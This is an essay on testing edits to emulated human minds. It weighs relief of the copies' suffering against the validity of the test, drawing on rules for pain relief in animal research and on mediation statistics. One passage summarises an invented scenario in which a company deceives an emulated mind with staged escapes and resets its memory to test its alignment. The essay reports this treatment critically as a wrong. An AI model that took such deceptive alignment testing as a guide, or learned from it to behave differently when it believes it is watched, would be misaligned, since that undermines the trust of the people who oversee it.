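# Reducing suffering without spoiling the experiment when testing edits to emulated minds

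## Testing edits on emulated minds, and what could hurt in a test

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the causal organization of a particular brain closely enough to behave, and perhaps feel, as that brain would. Nobody has yet made one from a human brain. Unlike with a biological person, engineers could change the settings of an emulated person's mind directly and copy the result as often as they liked. Some changes would be meant to enhance the mind, such as by improving memory or steadying attention, and a prudent engineer would try each one on a copy before many people adopted it.

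The copy might suffer during the trial. Testers could lower that risk by dulling the copy's emotions, anaesthetizing it, giving it an easy life during the trial or keeping the trial short. But each of these measures changes the mind being tested or its circumstances, and so may hide a shift in mood, values or judgement that the enhancement would cause in ordinary use. Few authors have written about this conflict in emulations, so the discussion here draws mostly on the long debate over pain relief in animal experiments, work with human patients, philosophy and some arithmetic.

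### Emulations, edits and runs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It could write in the diarist's style, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or say that it had none. The difference is decisive for testing because a change to a receptor in an emulation corresponds to a possible change in the original brain, whereas the diary model has no receptors to change.

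An edit is a change to an emulation's parameters that is meant as an enhancement. Among the many parameters, Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, mention some that describe the brain, such as receptor densities and synaptic connections, and others that belong only to the computation, such as the length of the time step and the number of bits per variable. They also describe a common variant of the COMT gene that is close to a natural edit. People with the variant tend to do better on tests of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. The gene codes for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and more available dopamine goes with better memory performance. An engineer could try to produce the same effect in an emulation by slowing that breakdown.

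A variant is a copy that carries an edit. Testers would start it from a snapshot, a saved state from which they can launch any number of identical copies. A run is one stretch of execution of one copy. Testers can start two copies from the same snapshot, edit only one, place both in the same surroundings and watch where they diverge, which no biological experiment allows. Another reason to test on copies first is the scale at which an edit could be sold. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that an emulation would cost far more to develop than to deploy, so its makers could sell copies in bulk soon after finishing it. A flaw in a popular edit would then be in every copy.

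A run has two durations, the time that passes on the clock and the subjective time the emulation lives through. Hardware running a thousand times faster than a biological brain would complete six subjective weeks, or 1,008 hours, in about one hour. A run that is brief by the clock can therefore be long for the emulation, and an engineer away for an hour could miss all of it.

### How far brain emulation has come

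According to the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, emulation has made meaningful progress only in small animals. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some basic behaviours in a simulated body, and models of the fruit fly's whole brain predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece of brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest such piece from a human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Laboratories have run simulations near the scale of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and served as feasibility tests of the hardware.

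Two events in 2026 advanced fly emulation. In March the startup Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The brain model came from a 2024 paper. The link to the body was new, but Eon had not released it, so outsiders could not check the claim. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. On 3 September, Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (2026) presented a wiring map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), the map covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years, including 44 person-years of manual checking. Two days after its publication, a graduate student, helped by an AI model, used it to steer a virtual fly in the video game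 Minecraft. One commenter felt sorry for the virtual fly because it could not smell anything.

A wiring map that steers a virtual fly is still some way from an emulation in the strict sense. Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring a neuron's function from its connections as an unsolved problem, and note that most models leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling by dopamine, serotonin and similar substances. This omission matters for tests of mood, because mood depends heavily on those chemicals. Their scale for grading a model's behaviour runs from learning over seconds to learning over years, and from no personality traits to a complete profile. A test for slow changes in somebody's character would need an emulation near the top of both ranges.

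Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first human brain emulation within the next few decades. One reason it gives for expecting one at all is that the estimated cost and time of mapping a mouse brain's wiring have fallen. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report estimated that human checking of the map would cost 7 to 21 billion dollars and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. The essay now gives about five years and 100 million dollars as plausible. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a few decades for a human emulation, but the two estimates are hardly independent, since both pieces come out of the same 2025 survey.

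### The precautionary rule

Better microscopes will not settle whether an emulation would feel anything. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat emulated animals while that remains unknown. As BioEdge reports it, it is best to assume that an emulation may have the same mental properties as its original, and to give it the care the original would deserve. Under this principle, if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail counts as cruel too. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg extended the idea to people, saying that even those who doubt that emulated people feel or have rights had better assume that they do.

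The rule is about how to act under uncertainty, so one can follow it without believing that software is conscious, as long as this is a realistic possibility. In an expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), respondents' median probability that computers could in principle have subjective experience was 90 percent. People who agree to answer such surveys may lean towards the idea, and the figure doesn't measure whether a given emulation would be accurate enough to have experiences, but it is still far too high for a laboratory to ignore.

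Everything that follows assumes Sandberg's rule. If the rule is overcautious and emulations feel nothing, there would be no moral reason to turn down the processes behind a low mood, but the measurement problem would remain. An accurate emulation of a person in low spirits would still speak and choose as that person does, and turning down those processes would still alter its choices.

### What could hurt

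Bradley and Saad use an invented scenario to describe what testing might involve. In 2080 a company, OpenMind, builds an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers. It wants her to be useful and aligned, meaning that her goals agree with human interests. Her mind is incoherent at first, and she thinks clearly only after millions of years' worth of processing. OpenMind then places her in staged situations, some of which deceive her into believing that she has escaped. Each time she makes an undesirable choice, it erases her memory, changes her parameters and tests her again. It induces stress, anxiety or fear alongside unwanted thoughts until she stops thinking them. Once she behaves well in everyday circumstances, it exposes her to social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals hold. OpenMind gives her a limited release after about ten million subjective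 years, which take just under two years of clock time. It releases her generally after about ten billion more subjective years, lived by many copies. Bradley and Saad find ten kinds of wrong in this treatment, including suffering, deception, confinement and the destruction of copies.

They say that Emma's history doesn't predict how a typical emulation would fare. It is useful here as an inventory, because testing an enhancement would involve many of the same operations: copying the mind, changing it, exposing it to something, recording the result and restoring the snapshot. Suffering could enter at several points. The edit itself may cause it by lowering mood or leaving the variant confused. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, warned that the first conscious machines would have all sorts of functional deficits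 and would also experience them. The tasks may hurt too, especially those that test how a mind behaves when somebody wrongs it. A variant that knows its situation may also dread the end of the run.

A test that goes badly can also leave a damaged emulation that it may be wrong to switch off. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's argument that if ethics forbids us to switch off a damaged human being, it also forbids us to switch off the corresponding emulation, so a laboratory might accumulate a large number of emulated "patients". Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems. Other researchers seem less concerned. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 study of simulated brain networks in Parkinson's disease that includes the passing remark that virtual interventions, unlike those on living patients, have no limitations. That attitude is probably harmless towards today's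 network models, but it would be alarming if carried over to emulated people.

A mitigation is any measure that testers add in order to lower the suffering of the minds they test. Four come up again and again:

- Dampening reduces the strength of affect, which is feeling with a positive or negative quality, while the emulation stays awake. Sandberg's virtual painkillers are a narrow form of it.
- Anaesthesia removes consciousness, or aims to, while some of the brain's processes continue.
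- Shorter runs leave less subjective time in which to suffer.
- Sheltered conditions keep loss, conflict, fear and exhaustion out of the surroundings.

Gizmodo notes that an emulated brain needs an emulated body and a simulated environment to function properly. That environment has no neutral setting, so somebody has to decide how pleasant to make it.

### What a test must catch, and where its result must hold

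Suppose a laboratory has an edit that may improve working memory. The easiest outcome to measure is the cognitive gain, for instance how many digits the variant can repeat backwards compared with its unedited twin. If the laboratory measured only that, it would learn very little about the edit's other effects. Linssen and Koene want tests of an emulated person to cover a comprehensive range of skills, partly because brain parameters interact. Studies of more than 200,000 people tie intelligence scores to hundreds of genetic loci, each with a tiny effect, and effects too subtle to notice individually could be large in combination.

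Tests of an enhancement, too, must measure more than skills. They must track the variant's mood, through its own reports and through signs such as lost interest or disturbed sleep. They must also track its values, meaning what it cares about and how it ranks those things, and its judgement, meaning the choices it makes when it applies those values to a particular case, such as whether to injure a stranger for some gain. A variant may still endorse kindness in a questionnaire but choose more harshly when it is tired and provoked.

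The following invented case will serve as the example throughout. One volunteer consents to a scan, and the laboratory stores a snapshot of the resulting emulation. The laboratory then makes an edit to improve working memory, perhaps by slowing the breakdown of dopamine, as the COMT variant seems to do. The edited emulations score higher from the first day. The edit may also lower their mood and make them more willing to harm strangers, and if it does, both changes appear only after several subjective weeks. The testers know none of this in advance. If both changes appear, the testers also don't know whether the low mood causes the willingness to harm or the edit causes each separately. The gene's link to memory comes from research on people, but the late effects on mood and morals are made up.

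The laboratory wants its test to be valid, which here means that the result holds in the target condition, where edited minds would live afterwards. For this edit, the target condition might be years of ordinary waking life, with work, friendships, quarrels and occasional funerals. Suppose the testers run an emulation for two subjective days in a quiet room with emotion turned down, and record a clear gain in memory and no other change. Their record is accurate, and repeating the run would confirm it, but the run gives no evidence of how the edited mind would fare six weeks into a hard period at work. Bradley and Saad's fictional company took this reasoning to a brutal conclusion, exposing Emma to bereavement because she might face it after release.

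However, a harsher test is not always more valid. A variant that spent its run in isolation and fear might turn gloomy and callous with or without the edit. If future users would never live like that, the test would cause real distress and give a misleading result. The conditions a test should reproduce may also differ from ordinary life. If edited minds were going to work only in short stretches, with their emotions permanently turned down, a short run with dampened emotion would be both more faithful and kinder.

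## Withholding pain relief in animal research

Scientists who operate on animals sometimes withhold painkillers afterwards because they expect the drugs to interfere with their results. This is the closest existing parallel to the choice that testers of edited emulations would face. Laws and committees govern the practice, and some researchers have run experiments to find out how much the drugs actually interfere. The dispute is mostly about analgesics, or painkillers, which relieve pain in an animal that is awake, rather than anaesthetics, which make an animal unconscious or numb part of its body during an operation.

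### The rules

*Pain in Laboratory Animals*, by the veterinarian Carbone (2011), traces today's rules to a framework that William Russell and Rex Burch published in 1959. They asked scientists to replace animals that can feel with something that cannot, to use fewer animals (reduction) and to make each one suffer less (refinement). They also separated direct suffering, which an experiment has to produce, from contingent suffering, which is a by-product. A study of pain may have to cause pain, but a study of treatments for advanced cancer needs animals with cancer, and their pain is a by-product that the researchers are not trying to measure.

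In 1970 Congress amended the Animal Welfare Act, the main federal law in the United States, to call for anaesthetics and painkillers whenever the laboratory's veterinarian considered them appropriate. A 1985 amendment gave the decision to a committee at each institution, on which the veterinarian has one vote. A scientist who wants to leave pain untreated must convince this committee that relief would interfere with the experiment. Under federal principles also from 1985, scientists should assume that whatever hurts people hurts animals, and should withhold relief for no longer than the science requires. Carbone reduces American policy to two norms, that scientists must justify causing significant pain and that it is possible for them to do so. Few procedures, if any, are ruled out entirely.

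In *Alleviating Pain and Distress in Laboratory Animals*, the American Association for Laboratory Animal Science asks for "compelling scientific justification" before a committee lets anyone withhold pain relief. The National Institutes of Health's *Guideline for Pain and Distress in Laboratory Animals*, revised in August 2026, requires staff in the agency's own laboratories to minimize pain "without compromising study objectives" and to give a scientific justification for any pain they cannot relieve. They must also document their search for gentler methods, check the animals at least once a day and name the person who decides when an animal has suffered enough. If unexpected pain occurs more than once, the scientist must report it immediately and either correct it or justify it.

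The European Union has a similar default in Directive 2010/63. Under Article 14, laboratories must use anaesthesia and analgesia, or another suitable method, to keep pain, suffering and distress to a minimum. They may omit anaesthesia if it would be more traumatic than the procedure or incompatible with the procedure's purpose, but never where serious injuries may cause severe pain. Pain relief after surgery is also required only if it is compatible with that purpose. The article also bans drugs that only hide the signs of pain.

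Unlike the American rules, the Directive also sets an upper limit on suffering. Article 15 sorts procedures by severity and forbids any that involve severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last and cannot be eased. Under Article 55, a member state may provisionally allow such a procedure for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons, but it must inform the European Commission, which then either authorizes the measure for a limited time or requires the state to revoke it.

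"Another suitable method" need not be a drug. *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research* (Bischoff, Musk and colleagues, 2026) recommends getting animals used to people, handling and routine examinations before a study begins. An animal that stays calm during an ultrasound scan needs no sedative, and Bischoff and colleagues expect its readings to be more representative than those of an animal under drugs or restraint. This method lowers distress and improves the data, but it takes staff time.

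American laboratories report animals in unrelieved pain or distress to the Department of Agriculture under Category E. Carbone found that the yearly total fell from roughly 100,000 around the turn of the century to about 76,000 in 2008 and 2009, or some 7 to 9 percent of the animals reported. These counts are old, and they are incomplete because the Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover laboratory-bred mice and rats. Carbone estimates that the species it does cover make up less than 1 percent of research mammals. Category E also includes animals that were frightened or hungry but not in pain. Its threshold has changed too. Surgery under anaesthesia with no painkiller afterwards was once reported as treated pain, but many institutions would now report it in Category E. *Pain Management for Animals Used in Science* (Fenwick, Duffus and Griffin, 2014) cites a survey in which Canadian committees approved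 withholding painkillers in protocols using 42,700 animals over 12 months, about 1.9 percent of national use.

### The argument for withholding relief

Carbone describes a scientist who wants to know whether a muscle growth factor helps the heart to recover from a heart attack. She opens a mouse's chest and ties off a coronary artery, so that part of the heart loses its blood supply. The mouse will be in pain when it wakes. Her veterinarian recommends an opioid such as morphine or an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, but drugs of both kinds act throughout the body. If the growth factor then fails to help, she won't know whether the factor is useless or the painkiller got in its way. Her case for withholding relief has three premises:

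1. The painkiller changes the system that she is measuring.
2. She cannot separate this change from the effect of the growth factor.
3. What she will learn is worth the pain of the untreated mice.

If the premises about measurement are true, the painkiller is a confound, a factor other than the one under study that changes the result and can be mistaken for the effect of the factor under study. A treatment may also remove part of the effect under study, which is a different problem and a more serious one for emulations. The scientist still needs the premise about value, because the risk of spoiling an experiment is no reason to withhold pain relief if the experiment is not worth doing.

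The case for withholding pain relief is strongest when the experiment is testing pain relief, because leaving a few animals untreated could spare many others from pain. To learn whether a new drug relieves arthritis pain, scientists usually compare treated animals with untreated ones. Suppose they instead gave the new drug to one group of cattle and an established drug to another, and both groups showed the same signs of pain. They couldn't tell whether both drugs had worked or neither had. *Uncontrolled pain* (2024) argues for keeping an untreated group in such trials. It warns that otherwise vets may give a useless drug to very large numbers of cattle, believing it works, and other researchers may stop looking for a better one.

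Most experiments that withhold relief aren't trials of painkillers, though, and for them each premise needs its own evidence.

### Whether the drug changes the result

Painkillers change the results of some experiments. *Refinement of the motorised laminectomy-assisted rat spinal cord injury model* (Vijayakumar Sreelatha, Palekkodan and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of stroke in mice in which the anti-inflammatory drug meloxicam shrank the area of dead brain tissue, so anyone testing a stroke treatment would want to avoid it. In the same study, the opioid buprenorphine left the damage unchanged. In experiments on arthritis in rats, morphine and paracetamol had effects against the disease, while gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, did not interfere. Buprenorphine had no influence on arthritis in males of one strain but apparently did in females of a related line, though the two laboratories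 had also induced the disease in different ways. A scientist can therefore seldom claim that "analgesics" would spoil an experiment, and has to say which drug would do so, in which animals, and why no other drug would work.

A laboratory in Virginia found that even a drug's formulation may matter. In *Increased incidence of weight-loss-associated humane endpoints in rats administered buprenorphine*, Lilova, Hernandez and colleagues (2024) reviewed the records of 140 rats from their studies of brain injury. Each rat had received one dose of slow-release buprenorphine 15 minutes after a blow to the brain or a sham operation (the same surgery without the blow). In 2019 and 2020, unexpectedly many rats lost so much weight that they reached a humane endpoint, a sign fixed in advance at which researchers end an animal's suffering, here by killing it. The laboratory switched to a different slow-release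 formulation in January 2021.

Excluding five rats killed for other reasons, 17 of the 74 rats on the original formulation reached a weight-related endpoint, compared with 7 of the 61 on its replacement. The losses on the original formulation were mostly among rats that had a brain injury and then a further procedure, such as an implanted pump or raised pressure inside the skull. Only 62 to 67 percent of these rats survived to the planned end of the study, whereas all the rats that had only the sham operation did. On the replacement, at least 75 percent of every group survived.

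This is weaker evidence against buprenorphine than it looks. Every rat in the analysis received one version or another of the drug, so the analysis can't show how many would have died without it, and rats with two injuries are likely to do worse whether or not they get a drug. Lilova and colleagues did not compare the formulations directly because the laboratory used them in different years. The doses also differed slightly. By a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as that between 17 of 74 and 7 of 61 about one time in ten. In earlier work from the same laboratory, without the additional procedures, rats on the original formulation kept their weight better than rats given saline.

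The early deaths could still have distorted the original studies. A rat killed on day 5 can't be measured on day 28, and if the sickest rats die early, the survivors make the injury look milder than it was. Lilova and colleagues also mention a more direct finding from their laboratory: a single dose of slow-release buprenorphine after brain injury changed the shape of glial cells, which support and protect neurons. That is a good reason to avoid the drug when studying how those cells respond to injury, but it might not be when studying something else.

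Researchers can also run experiments to test whether pain relief interferes with results. Vijayakumar Sreelatha and colleagues did this with 42 female rats, whose hind legs they paralysed by severely bruising the spinal cord. They divided the rats at random into six groups of seven. Five groups received different painkillers or combinations of painkillers for five days, and the sixth received saline. For eight weeks the researchers tracked the rats' weight and night-time activity and scored their facial expressions for signs of pain. They also tested how well each rat moved its hind legs and whether it recognized familiar objects, and at the end they counted surviving neurons. They concluded that pain relief improved the rats' wellbeing and did not affect the functional results.

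It is easier to accept that the treatment benefited the rats than that it did not interfere with the experiment. A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With seven rats in each group, a comparison of one treated group with the untreated one has 80 percent power only for a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, which would put the average treated rat above roughly 95 percent of the untreated ones. Pooling all 35 treated rats would reduce the detectable difference only to about 1.2 standard deviations, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect on recovery. The untreated rats also had some pain relief at the start, because the anaesthetic mixture given to all 42 rats contained ketamine, which NIH lists among the drugs for preventing pain after surgery.

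Scientists often withhold pain relief on less evidence than this. In the Canadian survey that Fenwick and colleagues cite, some said they withheld it because it had been proven to interfere with their results, and others only because it might. Almost any drug might interfere with almost any measurement, so a committee that accepts that possibility as a reason will find it hard to refuse any request to withhold relief.

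### Whether the scientist can separate the drug's effect

The simplest reply to the scientist testing the growth factor is that she can relieve every mouse's pain with the same painkiller, including the mice that get no growth factor. Suppose untreated hearts recover to a score of 50 and treated hearts to 60. If the painkiller lowers every score by 4, she will see 46 and 56. The difference is still 10, so she has measured the factor's effect correctly.

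The method fails if the painkiller blocks the growth factor. Both medicated groups might then score 46, and she would wrongly conclude that the factor does nothing. To check for this, she needs four groups, with and without the factor and with and without the painkiller. Two of these groups go without relief, but she has to run this comparison only once for a given drug and procedure. If it shows no interference, later experiments can give relief to all their animals. Carbone complains, among other things, that laboratories seldom measure the size of such effects. A painkiller is said to "interfere" whether it shifts a score by 1 point or by 20, but only the larger shift could justify much pain.

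Untreated pain can itself disturb a mouse's body and behaviour, which is another problem with the premise. *Side effects of pain and analgesia in animal experimentation* (Jirkof, 2017) reviews the effects of untreated pain on rodents and other animals. Such pain raises stress hormones, lowers insulin and testosterone, changes heart rate, reduces the number of natural killer cells (part of the immune system), and disturbs sleep, feeding and nest-building. Rats whose pain is relieved use an injured limb more, which helps the bone heal. Poorly managed acute pain can also become chronic. Jirkof concludes that leaving out pain relief is justifiable only in a few well-founded cases. Several of these changes could affect the scientist's mice. As Carbone points out, pain from the chest wound may make them breathe less deeply and eat less, and both could affect a healing heart.

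A researcher deciding whether to withhold pain relief has to ask whether the drug or the untreated pain would disturb her measurement more. *To Treat or Not to Treat* (Peterson, Nunamaker and Turner, 2017) found that committees often neglect the effects of unrelieved pain when they consider exceptions to treatment. This is perhaps because protocols list the drug as an addition but don't mention the pain.

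Anaesthesia during surgery makes the objection to painkillers look inconsistent. Anaesthetics depress breathing, lower blood pressure and act on the brain, sometimes with effects that outlast the operation. Yet no ethics committee would approve opening a conscious mouse's chest to get cleaner data. Scientists accept the disturbance, give all groups the same anaesthetic and describe it in their papers. They could do the same with a painkiller given the next morning, unless they can show that it disturbs the experiment more.

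Finally, the untreated mouse may be a poor model of the patient. People recovering from surgery, or living with cancer or arthritis, usually take something for the pain. A growth factor that works only without painkillers would be of little use to a hospital that gives them to everybody. The Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, therefore argues that an animal used to model a disease should get the pain relief a person with that disease would take. It admits that relief might affect results in early-stage research, which is a fair concession because a scientist still working out how a cell signal operates isn't yet modelling a patient's treatment.

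### Whether the knowledge is worth the pain

A committee that weighs knowledge against pain has to know how much pain there is. Fenwick and colleagues interviewed nine veterinarians, nine scientists and three people who were both, all working with animals in Canada in 2012. Five of the scientists and one veterinarian were confident that they could easily recognize pain in their own animals. One scientist who studied stroke judged pain by whether the rats were friendly the next day, and said they "never seem to hold a grudge against me". About half of the participants doubted their ability or found pain hard to recognize. A pain researcher said that animals showed no pain behaviour at all once pain had lasted longer than about 30 minutes.

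Twenty-one volunteers can't represent a profession, but other evidence supports the doubters. Fenwick and colleagues cite one study in which experienced observers were no better than beginners at detecting pain in rabbits, and a review that found people tend to see good welfare in animals under their own care. Carbone goes further in *How Animal Suffering Can Ruin Lab Experiments*, saying that observers miss animal suffering 90 percent of the time and that committees should therefore assume experiments hurt more than they seem to. He doesn't derive the figure, so it is best read as an experienced vet's impression. But if committees underestimate pain even half as badly, they have approved some experiments they would have rejected with better information.

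The value of the knowledge is uncertain too, partly because scientists often don't publish what pain relief they gave. Vijayakumar Sreelatha and colleagues cite a review of skull surgery in rats and mice in which 87.8 percent of cases from 2009, and 74.8 percent from 2019, lacked a report of anaesthesia and analgesia. Another review they cite found that only 30 percent of mice in studies with spinal surgery, and 10 percent of rats in studies of nerve pain, received painkillers after the operation. As Carbone notes of earlier surveys, animals may have received pain relief that wasn't reported. But without a report, readers can't tell whether two laboratories got different results because one left its animals in pain. Missing reports also make it harder to find less painful alternatives by searching the literature, as the US Department of Agriculture recommends.

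Scientists may be able to answer even an important question while causing less pain. *Applying refinement to the use of mice and rats in rheumatoid arthritis* (Hawkins, Armstrong and colleagues, 2015) recommends inducing arthritis in one joint instead of several wherever possible, because many of the relevant disease processes still occur and the animal can shift its weight to its other legs. It also advises soft bedding, food within easy reach and company for social species, and notes that surroundings that hold an animal's attention may reduce its perception of pain. It asks scientists to check whether these changes affect the variability of the data.

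Refinement can conflict with reduction when pain relief makes results more variable, because the number of animals an experiment needs rises with the square of the standard deviation. If a painkiller raised the standard deviation by 20 percent, the scientist would need 1.44 times as many animals for the same statistical power, or 14 or 15 treated mice instead of 10 untreated ones. Many people would prefer 15 comfortable mice to 10 in severe pain, but the rules don't specify how many extra animals a given reduction in pain justifies. Jirkof also lists untreated pain itself as a source of variability, and in experiments where it adds more than the painkiller does, relief would reduce both the suffering per animal and the number of animals.

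The case for withholding pain relief is therefore convincing only when a study is about pain or its treatment, or when good evidence shows that every suitable painkiller would alter what the researchers are measuring. A general concern about giving animals extra drugs is not a sufficient reason.

### What carries over to emulated minds

Some problems with analgesics come from chemistry and would disappear in software. *A Retrospective Report of Carprofen Administration as Post-Operative Analgesia Reveals Negative Effects* (2024) describes unwanted symptoms in rats after a laboratory adopted recommended doses of carprofen, and mentions that buprenorphine can make some rats eat things that are not food. Drugs also wear off, and animals of different strains break them down at different speeds. An engineer might dampen an emulation's affect at a constant strength for the whole run, without changing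 digestion or immunity. Two copies from one snapshot would not differ in strain or sex. We don't yet know whether affect can be dampened so selectively, but the side effects that dominate the animal debate give little reason to think it can't.

A more serious difference is that affect is part of what an edit test measures. In the growth factor experiment, the scientist is interested in heart muscle, so the mouse's pain is contingent suffering in Russell and Burch's sense, and giving every mouse the same painkiller can protect the comparison. With the memory edit, low mood and a greater willingness to harm strangers are both possible findings. If low mood causes that willingness, dampening low mood in both the variant and its unedited twin could leave them equally cheerful and equally kind, erasing the difference that the testers are looking for.

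Carbone describes experiments in which animals learn that one pattern beside a food dish signals a large but unlikely reward. Contented animals tend to bet on the large reward, while stressed ones tend not to, so their emotional state affects their decisions as well as their physiology. A scientist studying those decisions would have to consider that relieving distress could change the results.

The other replies to the case for withholding relief need similar care. Unrelieved pain spoils a heart study because it is not part of what the study is investigating. In an edit test, this is true only of distress that the testing causes, such as fear of the laboratory or dread of the end of the run. Removing that distress would make the test both kinder and more accurate, but low mood caused by the edit is a finding. The argument that a medicated mouse is a better model of a medicated patient supports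 the opposite conclusion here. If edited minds are going to live with their emotions intact, a variant with undampened emotions is the better model of them.

Animal research committees also treat killing as the ultimate painkiller, and it is the main way of managing pain in rodents with cancer. Carbone sums up the attitude of animal policy as "pain counts; death doesn't". A laboratory testing emulated minds could not simply do the same, because ending the run of a suffering copy of a person may itself be a harm, as Sandberg's argument about damaged emulations suggests.

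The burden of proof is easier to apply to emulations. A tester who wanted to leave an emulation's distress untreated would have to name the outcome that relief would spoil and produce evidence that it would. According to Bischoff and colleagues, British law counts giving an animal a drug to dull pain as a regulated procedure in its own right. By analogy, testers would also have to justify dampening an emulated person's feelings, because that too would be something done to the person.

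## How relief from suffering can change a test's result

A tester who claims that relief would spoil a result has to explain how. Suppose the testers of the memory edit dampen the copies' emotions to spare them distress. This might shift every copy's score by the same amount, edited or not. It might also block one of the ways the edit changes judgement, or alter how strongly the edit acts. If the testers dampen the unedited copies' emotions too, comparing the two groups cancels out an equal shift, but the other two effects still distort the result.

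The scores in this table are invented. They measure willingness to harm strangers, so a higher score is worse. In ordinary life, the edit always adds 5 points.

| What dampening does | Unedited, ordinary life | Edited, ordinary life | True effect | Unedited, dampened | Edited, dampened | Effect in the dampened test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts all scores (confound) | 20 | 25 | 5 | 17 | 22 | 5 |
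| Blocks the path through mood (mediator) | 20 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Weakens the edit's action (interaction) | 20 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 22 | 2 |

### Confounds

Suppose dampening lowers every score by 3 points. Testers might dampen only the variants, because only the variants carry an untried edit. They would then compare a dampened variant at 22 with an undampened twin at 20 and report an effect of 2 points. Dampening the twin as well would lower its score to 17 and give the correct effect of 5 points, just as giving every mouse the painkiller corrects the result in the growth factor study.

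Rodriguez, Klimko and colleagues (2026), in *Buprenorphine extended-release (Ethiqa XR) impacts the immunological response in mice*, found that a slow-release painkiller changed immune signalling by itself. They gave the drug to healthy mice of two strains and compared them with untreated mice, five to a group. In the lungs of one strain, 13 of 35 signalling proteins were higher in the treated mice. The researchers did not correct for making so many comparisons, but at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance would produce only about two differences among 35. The lungs of the other strain showed five differences, which is less convincing. If only one group in an immune study received the drug, researchers could mistake its effects for those of the treatment under test.

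Dampening suffering equally in all copies can hide a difference between them, even if it would lower every score by the same amount, because scores can't fall below the bottom of the scale. Suppose unedited copies score 3 and variants score 8 on a scale that stops at 0, and dampening would take 10 points off each. Every copy would then score 0, and the difference would disappear. The testers could restore it by using more tempting dilemmas, on which even dampened copies sometimes choose to do harm.

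### Paths through mood

A mediator is a state through which the edit produces part of its effect. Mood would be a mediator if the memory edit lowered it and low mood then made the copies readier to harm strangers. Let c be the change in judgement that the edit causes directly, a the change that it causes in mood, and b the change in judgement that follows from each one-point rise in mood. The edit's total effect on judgement is then

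c + ab

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the total effect as what an ordinary controlled experiment measures, when the experimenter sets the treatment and lets everything else follow. The controlled direct effect is the difference the treatment makes when the experimenter also holds the intermediate variables at a chosen level. If dampening holds mood at the same level in variants and twins, the edit can't change mood, so the effect through mood (ab) drops out and the test measures only the direct effect (c).

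Suppose the memory edit lowers mood by 2 points, so a = −2, and each point of lost mood adds 2 points to the willingness to harm, so b = −2. Then ab = 4. With a direct effect of c = 1, edited minds become 5 points more willing to harm strangers in ordinary life, but only 1 point more willing in a fully dampened test. The testers might well approve the edit. Dampening the unedited twins would not have revealed the problem, because their mood had not fallen and so dampening did not change their scores.

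The error can also go the other way. Suppose low mood makes the copies listless, so that each point of lost mood takes 1.5 points off their willingness to harm anyone. Then b = 1.5 and ab = −3. If the direct effect is c = 3, the total effect is 0, and users in ordinary life would choose as they did before. But the dampened test would show a 3-point increase, a false alarm. Statisticians call this pattern suppression, because the path through mood hides the direct effect until someone holds mood fixed. The alarm is false only for users whose mood stays low. A user who had the edit and then took something to cheer up might really become 3 points more willing to do harm.

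Testers can make the same mistake without dampening anybody, by recording each copy's mood in an ordinary run and then "correcting for mood" in the analysis. They are then estimating c again, and 5 points shrink to 1. The calculation can't reveal the mistake because mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds, according to *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000). The testers have to use what they know about the edit to decide whether low mood is part of what the edit does or a nuisance that happened to affect some runs.

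Animal researchers also have to rule out some ways of relieving pain. *Effects of buprenorphine on model development in an adjuvant-induced monoarthritis rat model* explains that anti-inflammatory painkillers are unsuitable in studies of inflammatory arthritis because they interfere with the development of the disease. Inflammation both hurts the rat and damages the joint, so a drug that reduces it removes part of what the researchers want to observe. They can look for a painkiller that works differently, such as buprenorphine. Testers of the memory edit may have no such alternative. If low mood both hurts the copies and changes their choices, a treatment that lifts the mood by any mechanism will also remove its influence on those choices. The testers would have to remove the mood's unpleasantness while leaving its influence intact, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

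### What a dampened test does measure

A dampened test measures an edit's controlled direct effect, which is its effect while mood is held level. The total effect also includes whatever the edit does by changing mood. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. A health service that wants to know how much the drug will help people who take aspirin as they please needs the total effect. If it is deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment, it needs the direct effect at each level of aspirin. Likewise, an employer who plans to keep its edited workers' moods permanently level needs the controlled direct effect, while a person who will live with the edit needs the total effect.

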